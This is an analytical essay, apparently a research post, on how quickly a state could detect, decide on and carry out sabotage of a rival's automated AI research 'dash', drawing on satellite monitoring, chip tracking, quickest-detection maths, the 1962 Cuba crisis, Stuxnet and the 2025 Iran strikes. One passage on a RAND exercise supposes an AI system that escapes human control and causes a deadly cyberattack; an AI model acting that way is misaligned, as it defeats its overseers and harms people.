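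But a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks the same from above as one used to design the next generation of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which surveys detection methods, rates satellites as unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for the largest sites, but Epoch often can't tell who is using a building, because AI companies rent much of their computing power under secret arrangements.

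Infrared images can show whether a data centre is running. Its chips work and need cooling around the clock, so its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. This helps analysts tell a data centre from other buildings, but it also means a site already at full load may look no different when its owner gives it a new task.

A leading state could also try to hide its machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and less reliable for smaller ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data centre on the seabed might escape notice completely once running, but that satellites would probably detect its construction or maintenance. Many small sites would be harder to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers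 a training run spread over 130 hidden clusters, each equivalent to 16 H100s, which one or two full-time technicians could maintain.

Hidden clusters of this kind are a serious problem for a treaty that has to hold for many years, but they matter less for a short breakout, which needs a lot of computing power at once. All 130 clusters together would have about a fortieth of the capacity of the Horinger site, and Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. A state in a hurry would do better to use large, known data centres and hide only what it runs on them.

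### Chips and people

Chip purchases give shorter notice than construction. Epoch assumes about three months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

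A rival that knows who owns the chips still doesn't know what they are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without better records of who the customers are. A dash could also run on chips bought years earlier for ordinary commercial reasons, so there would be no new purchases for a rival to notice.

A company that starts a dash might also stop publishing research, move its best engineers to a guarded site or forbid them to travel. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but American physicists had begun withholding their papers about two years earlier. A similar gap would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already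 keep most of their best methods from one another.

Large secret projects can also stay out of public view for a long time. In December 2025 Reuters revealed that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML had managed to make. According to Newser's summary of the findings, *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*, the effort had run for six years, involved thousands of engineers and produced the prototype in early 2025. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers worked on it under false names. The public therefore learned of the prototype most of a year after its completion, though Western intelligence services may have known sooner.

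An AI dash would probably leave fewer human traces than that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds AI research harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Automation widens this gap, because a project whose researchers are mostly AI systems has fewer people who might talk, resign or change sides.

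### Stolen secrets and released models

Information from inside the project is the best evidence of what the machines are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and think that well-resourced states can get the companies' information. A deterring state that already reads the project's internal messages might learn of a dash within days, but one without such access may need far longer. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state operations that last for years and combine hacking AI projects with recruiting insiders, so a deterring state would probably be too late if it began looking for sources only once it suspected a dash.

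Even good access can fail when it is needed most, because a leading state that plans a dash has every reason to tighten security just before it begins. A service whose sources go quiet can't be sure whether a dash has started or the company has only improved its security. The intelligence it does receive may be fake. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood intelligence services with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important. A cautious service will therefore want a second source before it takes an intercepted message to the president, and finding one may take weeks.

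Released models give a rival good evidence of capability, because it can test them itself within days. But companies may release their best models late or never. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources. The sources described internal models far more capable than anything either company had released, and said that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

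The size of that gap matters to a rival that plans around public models. In the twelve-doubling model, a rival that overlooks three doublings expects the breakout to take 18 months when only seven and a half remain. But the Axios report shows how freely people in these companies still talk. Anthropic also publishes the share of its research that AI does with little supervision, which is close to what a deterring state would most like to know. It would probably stop such disclosures if it joined a national dash.

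### When the machines are already running

A dash is hardest to notice when it needs no new buildings, chips or staff. The leading state already has large data centres and its AI already does part of the research, and the people in charge then let it do the rest. Outside observers may see no change, because the data centres were already busy and giving off heat.

Customers might notice if the state took all the computing power for research, because services would slow down or close, but it may not need that much. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that a tenth of the tokens OpenAI can generate in a day would equal the work of two million researchers. If the state took that share, customers might notice only a price rise or a tighter limit on use. The research would also need chips for experiments, so the true share is higher, but companies already set aside large amounts of computing power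 for them.

By tracking data centres, the deterring state can still learn which projects have enough chips for a dash, where they are, and how large a dash they could support, but not when the dash begins. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the arrival of artificial general intelligence may be "neither discrete nor observable" and recommends that the United States track the performance of frontier systems as well as the inputs.

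### What happened at Natanz and Fordow

Iran's two best-known enrichment plants show how long a large project can stay hidden. Iran began building the plant at Natanz in about 2000 or 2001, and an exiled opposition group made it public in August 2002, after roughly one and a half to two years of work. Iran later told the IAEA that it had begun building the second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, in the second half of 2007, although satellite images suggested earlier work there. The American, British and French leaders revealed that plant in September 2009, about two years after the start date Iran gave.

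Those periods measure how long the public was unaware, so they may overstate the lag for intelligence services. American officials said in 2009 that they had watched Fordow for several years. Establishing the site's purpose took them far longer than finding it. In its early stages it could have served many purposes, so they waited until the construction could only be meant for centrifuges.

The delay did little harm in either case, because neither plant had enriched any uranium when the world learned of it. Building the plants was part of Iran's path to a weapon and took up most of the time they were hidden. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds a similar pattern more widely. International safeguards focused on the sites that states declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but all of those weapons programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. An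 AI dash on existing machines has no construction phase during which it could be detected, and a delay of even one year would be longer than most of the breakout times that seem plausible.

### Missed dashes and false alarms

Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), focuses on poor visibility. He warns that American spies could miss a dash by failing to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model architecture, and China could then reach superintelligence first. They could also raise a false alarm if they see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and risk retaliation.

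Arnold traces these errors to four problems. One is that the things easiest to count (computing power, chips and data centres) may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning more from less data can matter as much, and none of them shows up on a satellite image. Another is that progress may come in sudden spurts, so a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals clearly understand what has happened.

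He also points out that many laboratories work on frontier AI, at least a dozen in the United States, and that some spread their work over several sites. A rival has to watch them all. This problem is probably smaller for a dash than for AI research in general, since few companies have enough chips to run a large automated workforce. Finally, spies who can tell how far a project has got can often steal its methods too, so the leading state will treat even defensive spying as a threat. It may respond with more secrecy and with disinformation that makes its progress look slower than it is.

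Arnold's main example of surprise is R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on comparable models, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. Financial markets fell. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief*, a security news site, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The site inferred that the intelligence agencies had given no warning of what DeepSeek had achieved.

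DeepSeek, however, had made its progress public. It released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and the large model underneath it in December, with a technical paper. American officials could have seen the warning signs but gave them too little weight, perhaps because they were watching chips. This makes the episode more worrying for a deterring state, since a project that tried to hide would be harder to track. But the episode also proves less than Arnold suggests. R1 roughly caught up with American models and gave China no decisive advantage, and an intelligence service would probably watch the acknowledged leader more closely than it watched a small company that was behind.

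Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least proposes remedies such as talks, transparency and verification. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM makes the race more dangerous, but it doesn't solve the timing problem. If the deterring state learns of the dash too late, its threat fails, even if every other policy suffers from the same poor visibility. Their claim that a recursion would take months to years is more relevant to timing, but it covers only the breakout time and not the detection lag.

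### The price of fewer false alarms

The less evidence a state requires before it acts, the less likely it is to miss a dash, but the more likely it is to sabotage a harmless project. Statisticians study this trade-off in the theory of quickest detection, which covers how soon an observer can detect a change in a stream of data.

Suppose an analyst in the deterring state collects evidence every week. She works out how many times as likely that evidence would be during a dash as during ordinary business, and multiplies a running score by that number. Evidence that is half as likely during a dash, for example, halves the score. The score starts at 1, and she resets it to 1 whenever it falls below that, so that years of quiet don't delay the detection of a later dash. She raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, H.

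During a dash the score tends to grow. Let I be the average weekly increase in its natural logarithm, in nats, which measures how much information the evidence carries. If I is 0.5, the score typically grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, each week. It takes about ln(H)/I weeks to rise from 1 to the threshold H.

In ordinary times the score mostly stays low, but a run of misleading weeks will sometimes carry it over the threshold. The theory guarantees that such false alarms come at least H weeks apart on average. If the state can accept one false alarm every T weeks, the analyst can set H equal to T, and the expected lag is

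D ≈ ln(T) / I.

With 0.5 nats of evidence a week and one false alarm a year, T is 52, its logarithm is 3.95, and D is about 8 weeks. With one false alarm in ten years, T is 520, its logarithm is 6.25, and D is about 12.5 weeks. The next table adds a weaker and a stronger stream of evidence.

| Average time between false alarms | Lag at 0.25 nats a week | Lag at 0.5 nats a week | Lag at 1 nat a week |
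|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10 years | 25 weeks | 12½ weeks | 6 weeks |
| 100 years | 34 weeks | 17 weeks | 8½ weeks |

In this model, at 0.5 nats of information a week, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only four and a half weeks to the lag. Doubling that rate halves the lag at any level of caution. A well-placed informant, or inspections agreed by both sides, would therefore help a deterring state more than a greater willingness to act on rumours.

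The formula also quantifies Arnold's point about having many laboratories to watch. If the deterring state watches ten projects and accepts one false alarm per project every ten years, it will have about one a year in total. To keep the total at one every ten years, it must accept only one per project every century, which raises the lag from 12½ weeks to 17.

Nobody has measured how many nats of evidence an intelligence service gets each week about a rival's AI projects, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The formula is also an approximation that works best when false alarms are very rare. If the weekly evidence follows a bell curve, a more exact calculation gives about 5 weeks instead of 8, and about 9 instead of 12½.

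Other simplifications make the formula too optimistic. It assumes that the analyst knows what the evidence would look like during a dash, although nobody has seen one. It treats each week's evidence as independent, so an analyst who hears the same rumour from three people who share a source will count it three times and gain confidence too fast. It also assumes that evidence starts to arrive on the first day. If a dash on existing machines produces no evidence for six weeks, those six weeks must be added to the calculated lag. If it never produces any, I is zero and the analyst will not detect it at any threshold. Finally, D is an average, so some dashes would go unnoticed for much longer.

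An alarm can also be weak evidence of a dash. Suppose a real dash happens once in ten years and the analyst's method gives one false alarm a year. Over ten years, leaders receive about eleven alarms, ten of them false. If they know this, they will hesitate at each one. If the method instead gave one false alarm in ten years, about half the alarms would be real. That might justify milder measures, but it would still be weak grounds for bombing a data centre.

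How many false alarms to accept is a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

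A short breakout removes much of that choice. If the evidence is worth 0.5 nats a week, then to notice a six-week dash after four weeks, the deterring state would have to accept a false alarm every seven weeks according to the simple formula, or every seven months according to the more exact calculation. It would then have two weeks left to decide and act.

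## How long leaders take to decide and authorize

The decision delay, A, covers only the time a government spends on evidence it already has. Time spent waiting for another report counts as detection lag.

The example begins in mid-January 2029, when the two informants report that human staff no longer choose the leading state's experiments. The table divides the deterring state's decision into five parts, with invented durations.

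| Part of the decision | Duration | What the state can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree on what the evidence means | 2 weeks | Which signs count, and who settles disagreements |
| Leaders accept that it warrants force | 3 weeks | A red line, but not whether a given project has crossed it |
| They consult lawyers and allies | 2 weeks | The legal case and most allied objections |
| They choose an option | 6 days | A short list, with likely effects and risks |
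| They give the order | 1 day | Who may give it and who receives it |

If the reports arrive on 15 January, the order goes out eight weeks later, on 12 March. Thorough planning might halve the analysts' time and cut the last three parts to a total of three days. The order would then go out on 15 February, and the leaders would have spent three of those four and a half weeks deciding whether the evidence warrants force. Even if they had announced a red line years earlier, they couldn't judge whether an ambiguous report about a particular project was good enough to risk a war over until they had the report.

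### Eight days in 1962, six months in 2007

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in western Cuba. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. He and his advisers argued for most of a week over air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy settled on the blockade over the weekend of 20 and 21 October and announced it on television on the 22nd, eight days after the flight. The navy began to enforce it on the 24th.

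Several things made this fast. Kennedy had warned publicly in September that Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues, so his government hardly had to debate whether they mattered. Analysts already knew the weapon in the photographs from Soviet manuals. American ships and aircraft were close by, and the missiles would soon be ready to fire, which discouraged delay. Kennedy also told his main allies what he had decided instead of asking them. His government spent nearly all the time choosing an option. Kennedy thought that time well spent, and said in a television interview that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act in the first 24 hours.

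Israel took far longer to decide to bomb a reactor in Syria. In early March 2007 its foreign intelligence service, Mossad, obtained photographs of a nuclear reactor inside a building in the eastern desert. The reactor was much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israel took the evidence to Washington in April, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush refused in July. On 5 September Israel's security cabinet approved an Israeli strike, and aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight.

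Israel had settled the general principle in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor and declared that it would not let an enemy build weapons of mass destruction. But it spent about three months waiting for its ally's answer. It also feared a war with Syria only a year after its war in Lebanon, and a new defence minister wanted more preparation. Part of the six months was therefore preparation time, which the public record doesn't cleanly separate from the time spent deciding. Israel did have a deadline, because Olmert's government expected the reactor to start up within months, and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material.

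The United States had the same photographs as Israel but declined to attack. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building held a reactor, but they had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies told him the reactor was part of a weapons programme. A data centre full of busy chips would leave friendly governments much more room to disagree about whether the evidence warranted force.

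Neither case transfers easily to a nuclear-armed state that leads in AI. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in 1962, but the United States had many more, and overwhelming conventional strength around Cuba, and Kennedy still chose a blockade, which destroyed nothing. Syria had no nuclear weapons, and Israel stayed silent after the raid to make it easier for Syria not to retaliate. A state that is behind in AI and faces a nuclear power may have neither advantage.

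Both cases also come from the minority in which leaders acted. American officials studied ways to stop China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A is undefined in a case like that because leaders never gave the order.

### No event that forces a decision

AI research offers no evidence of a threat as definite as the missile Kennedy could point to, and Delaney argues that there is no clear point at which a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to attack. The leading state can exploit this by enlarging its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no step is large enough to provoke a response. Delaney calls this salami-slicing, and it is much like Iran's creep-out. For example, Anthropic's AI systems took over a growing share of its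 research between March and August 2026, but it would be hard to say in which week a foreign cabinet should have become alarmed.

CNAS divides the competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four phases: both states pursue it, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The right policy depends on the phase, but governments may not be able to tell which one they are in. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, which raises the risk of miscalculation.

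Delaney replies that vague red lines can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if its jets never faced consequences. This is a good point about the time before a dash, but once a dash may have begun, leaders who left their red line vague still have to agree on where it is.

A simple calculation shows what they have to weigh. Let p be the probability that the rival project is a real dash that will otherwise succeed, q the chance that sabotage would stop it, and r the risk that sabotage would start a war as bad as losing to the dash. Sabotage is then worth the risk only if

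p × q > r, or p > r/q.

If sabotage has an even chance of working and a 10 per cent risk of war, leaders should act when they are more than 20 per cent sure of the dash. If the risk of war is 30 per cent, they need to be more than 60 per cent sure. In the earlier example of an analyst who gives one false alarm a year, about 9 per cent of the alarms are real, which is too few to meet either threshold. With one false alarm in ten years, about half are real, which is enough to justify sabotage if the risk of war is 10 per cent but not if it is 30 per cent.

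Waiting brings more evidence but leaves less time for sabotage to work. Suppose leaders are 15 per cent sure that a dash is under way, and sabotage would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it and a 10 per cent risk of causing a war. They need to be 20 per cent sure before they act, so they wait. A month later they are 40 per cent sure, but the chance of stopping the dash has fallen to 20 per cent, so they now need to be 50 per cent sure. They wait again, and the dash succeeds even though both decisions were reasonable.

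Leaders may also struggle to take superintelligence or sabotage seriously. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current international norms, and a government might not rethink its policy in time. Delaney still puts the chance at about 60 per cent that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, if it expected American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He adds that strategic ideas can change quickly, as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

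### What simulated cabinets argued about

RAND has been rehearsing AI crises with officials and analysts in two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 participants play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. They get news of a fictional crisis in two instalments and recommend a response to each. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about the first year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

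*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario closest to a dash. The scenario begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. The intelligence gave the players the Party's goal and target date, which a real government would be lucky to know, but they still had to judge whether the technical claims were true. They also disagreed about how long the winner's advantage would last and what it would be worth.

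Many players wanted to speed up American AI through investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI recommended slowing China down or speeding the United States up. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players' sense of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first state to reach it would gain a decisive advantage favoured the most aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

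In another scenario, a huge cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). The players mainly discussed who was to blame, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if an AI system had escaped human control, they needed China's help at once to contain it.

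The players asked for a faster way to identify the attacker. Meanwhile, they looked for precautions that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. They also said the United States had no detailed plan for such a crisis. A cabinet that suspects a breakout could get stuck in much the same way, since it would be hard to negotiate limits with a rival while sabotaging its main project. In the scenario the uncertainty ends after a week, but in a real crisis it could last longer.

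The players spent much of their time on what the facts were and how much was at stake. This is some evidence of what would take up a government's time, but two-hour exercises with a fixed script can't measure how long a government would take.

An exercise on sabotage itself might show more. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who wrote the CNAS report, recommended one on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. The options range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If he is right, leaders would need less certainty before they act. Stokes also said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would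 justify intervening. That would address the slowest part of the decision, provided that the people who do the exercise are still in office when the crisis comes.

### Who can give the order

Once leaders are convinced, they can give the formal order quickly, though the approval process depends on the kind of sabotage. In the United States, covert action by the CIA requires a written finding from the president, and a military strike on a nuclear-armed rival would also be the president's decision, but military cyber operations can be approved more quickly.

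Under a directive that President Obama signed in 2012, cyber operations likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval, after a review by several departments. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that it allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. Lawfare describes this framework as the internal rules on when commanders may use cyber capabilities without going to the president. Ney wanted the Pentagon, including its lawyers, to develop, review and approve operations at "warp-speed".

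The Biden administration reconsidered the arrangement in 2022. One person familiar with the review called the delegation "highly unusual", according to SC Media's *Trump era cyber authorities to DOD Cyber Command under review*. Congressman Mike Gallagher urged the president not to change it, arguing that fast cyber operations deter adversaries such as Russia (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022). Press reports later that year indicated that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority.

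The second Trump administration has moved further towards offensive operations. Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported plans to re-examine NSPM-13. An August 2026 memorandum allows vetted American companies to run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it excludes state-directed hackers. The companies need written government approval, in a process that the law-firm note *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* likens to the one under NSPM-13. In September 2026, officials were previewing a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasizes offensive operations, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

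Probably none of this delegated authority would cover an attack on a nuclear power's most important technology project. Even a secretary of defense with the legal power to order one would almost certainly ask the president first. Delegation therefore saves days at the end of the process but few of the weeks before that.

If the United States leads in AI, China is probably the state that has to decide, and outsiders know much less about how it would decide. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In April 2024 China created a Cyberspace Force directly under the commission. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, also runs hacking operations. China hasn't published rules on who may approve a destructive cyberattack, including whether anyone below Xi can.

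Such a concentrated system could decide very quickly. Delaney thinks it is somewhat accurate to treat China as a single actor that makes coherent decisions, and less accurate for the United States, where private companies make many of the key choices about AI. But how quickly leaders decide also depends on what information reaches them. By January 2026 Xi had removed or placed under investigation five of the six officers who had joined him on the commission in 2022. That leaves fewer people to object to an order, and perhaps fewer who would risk bringing him an uncertain warning.

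A reasonable range for A is one week to six months, with a central guess of one to two months. One week assumes the conditions of 1962: a red line already announced, undisputed evidence and forces close at hand. Six months is about how long Israel took, including some preparation. The central guess assumes a government that has already considered sabotage but still has to be persuaded that the time has come.

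### What a ladder costs

These figures are each for a single order. A state that climbs the MAIM escalation ladder needs a separate order for each rung, and before giving the next one it has to let the last act of sabotage take effect and find out whether the dash has slowed. Delaney counts gradual escalation as a strength because small attacks show the leading state where the red lines are, but the dash may continue while that state learns them.

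Suppose the deterring state gets evidence eight weeks into a breakout, takes four more weeks to decide, and has already prepared three measures to try in order: covert sabotage, an open cyberattack and a physical attack. Each step takes three weeks, one for the measure to take effect, one to assess the result and one to agree on what to do next.

| Rung | Order | Effect | Assessment complete | Next decision |
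|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 14 | Week 15 |
| Open cyberattack | Week 15 | Week 16 | Week 17 | Week 18 |
| Physical attack | Week 18 | Week 19 | Week 20 | Week 21 |

The full ladder takes nine weeks. If only the physical attack can stop the dash, it does so in week 19, whereas the same attack would have taken effect in week 13 if the leaders had ordered it first. In general, with n rungs and k weeks between orders, starting at the bottom delays the top rung by

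(n − 1) × k

weeks, which here is six. A dash that needs 26 weeks leaves room for the whole ladder. One that needs 17 weeks doesn't: an immediate physical attack would arrive four weeks early, but the ladder reaches its last rung two weeks late.

Covert sabotage and cyberattacks can make up for some of the time spent trying them before a physical attack. If the sabotage delays the breakout by two weeks and the cyberattack delays it by another four, together they offset the six weeks spent on them. But the leading state may also use those six weeks to guard its buildings and spread its work over more sites, so that a physical attack in week 19 does less damage than one in week 13.

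A week is also optimistic for assessing the damage. Covert sabotage works best when it looks like an ordinary fault, but in that case even the leading state's own engineers may not know for some time how much they have lost. The deterring state has to judge the damage through the same sources that took eight weeks to reveal the dash, and it may lose some of them once the leading state realises it is under attack.

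Kennedy's quarantine was also a low rung. It kept further weapons out of Cuba, but work continued on the missiles already there, and American forces prepared for air strikes in case it failed. On 28 October, six days after the television address, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ships carried the missiles home on deck, where American aircraft could photograph and count them. A state that agreed to stop its automated research could not demonstrate compliance this way, because it would have no such cargo.

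## How long sabotage takes to prepare and how long its effect lasts

An order to sabotage a project takes effect quickly only if the deterring state has already done most of the preparation. In the running example, the leading state's twelve-month dash began on 1 October 2028, the evidence arrived on 15 January 2029, and leaders gave the order on 12 March. A team with a tested plan and working access might need one more week, which would leave over six months before the dash ended. A team that started from nothing on 15 January and needed a year would be ready three and a half months after the dash had succeeded.

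The damage also has to last. If the sabotage in March costs the leading state only two weeks, the dash still succeeds in mid-October.

### Where the time goes

Writing the hostile software is often the quickest part of a cyber operation. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied about 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The median exploit took 22 days to develop.

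Most of the remaining work is specific to one target. The attackers have to get into the right network and stay there unnoticed. They have to learn what equipment it controls and how its operators would react, rehearse on similar equipment, and have everything in place in case the order to attack comes. Rehearsal could be especially hard for a state that is behind in AI, because it may struggle to buy the chips its rival uses.

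A deterring state that already spies on the project, for example by reading its rival's messages, has done some of the preparation for sabotage. But sabotage tends to expose the access it relies on.

Sabotage can take much longer to prepare than its effects last. On 23 December 2015, hackers whom Western governments later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. The companies restored power within about six hours.

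### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for such disappointing results in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that cyber operations work by subversion, turning an adversary's own systems against it. Subversion takes few resources and is easy to deny. But the attacker depends on systems that somebody else designed and can change, and the operation usually fails if the owner notices it too early.

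Maschmeyer concludes that increasing an operation's speed, the intensity of its effects or the attacker's control over them tends to reduce the other two. Attackers in a hurry learn less about the target, so they do less damage or do it less predictably. Those who want a large effect need longer, and run a greater risk of discovery or of damage spreading where they didn't intend it.

Two later operations against Ukraine fit the pattern. In December 2016 hackers attacked the grid again with more sophisticated software, and part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware caused far more damage, about $10 billion by an American estimate, but it spread to dozens of countries and hit companies in Russia itself.

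A deterring state must act quickly to sabotage a short breakout, so if it hasn't prepared, it must give up intensity or control. Weak sabotage delays the breakout only briefly. Uncontrolled sabotage might damage hospitals or power supplies and so raise the risk of war, in which case leaders would need to be surer that a breakout was under way before ordering the sabotage.

The trilemma is a tendency found in a small number of cases, and the public record leaves out any operation that worked and stayed secret. The cases also come from a time when people did nearly all the work. If AI makes it much easier to learn how a target works, attackers could perhaps move faster without giving up as much of the trilemma's other two goals.

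### Why readiness wears off

A state with access to a network can lose it at any time, because the owner may update software, replace machines or move the project to another site, usually without knowing about the intrusion. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, calls cyber weapons "transitory" for this reason in *A Matter of Time* (2018).

Ablon and Bogart found that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. Defenders can now also use AI to search for flaws, so exploits probably don't last as long today. Access to a particular network may be even shorter-lived, because it can depend on several things all staying the same.

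Some intruders keep their access for years. *Red Kraken*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Analysts judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis. American agencies said in 2024 that the access had lasted at least five years in some cases. Access to AI companies may not last as long, because they replace their equipment every few years, whereas utilities run theirs for decades.

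The cost of staying ready can be put in a simple formula. If access lasts L months on average and takes W months to rebuild after a loss, the state is ready for a fraction

L / (L + W)

of the time. With access that lasts 12 months and takes six to rebuild, it is ready two-thirds of the time. Over ten years it has to rebuild that access six or seven times. A second, independent way in raises the fraction to eight-ninths, and a third to 96 per cent.

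Those gains disappear if all three fail together, which is likely if the leading state tightens security just before it begins a breakout. The deterring state would then again need six months or more to prepare when the breakout starts.

Physical weapons stay usable for longer. A missile can be stored for years, and a data centre can't move, but knowledge of which building to target goes out of date.

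### Two operations against Iran

The best-documented cyber sabotage and one of the best-documented air strikes both targeted Iran's nuclear programme. The dates below come from public reporting and later technical analysis.

| | Stuxnet | American strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known preparation | November 2005 | 2009 |
| Main effect | Late 2009 and early 2010 | 22 June 2025 |
| Time from preparation to effect | About four years | About 16 years |
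| Execution | Months | About 18 hours' flight to the target |
| Damage | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges | Severe damage at three sites |
| Estimates of the setback | Almost none to two years | A few months to several years |

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The security company Symantec traced the worm's origins to November 2005 and found that an early version was in circulation two years later. According to press accounts, its makers tested it on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, and it was of little use after that.

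It did limited damage for all that work. MIRI estimates that the operation affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Obama administration officials nevertheless estimated that the operation had set Iran back 18 months to two years. The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without the sabotage.

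The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 were quick to carry out but took years to prepare. Seven bombers flew for about 18 hours, spent less than half an hour over Iran, and dropped 14 of America's largest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz. A submarine fired missiles at a third site. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that a military analyst had begun studying Fordow in 2009. No existing bomb could destroy a plant that deep inside a mountain, so the Pentagon spent years developing and testing one that might. By the time of the strikes, Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days and had badly weakened its air defences.

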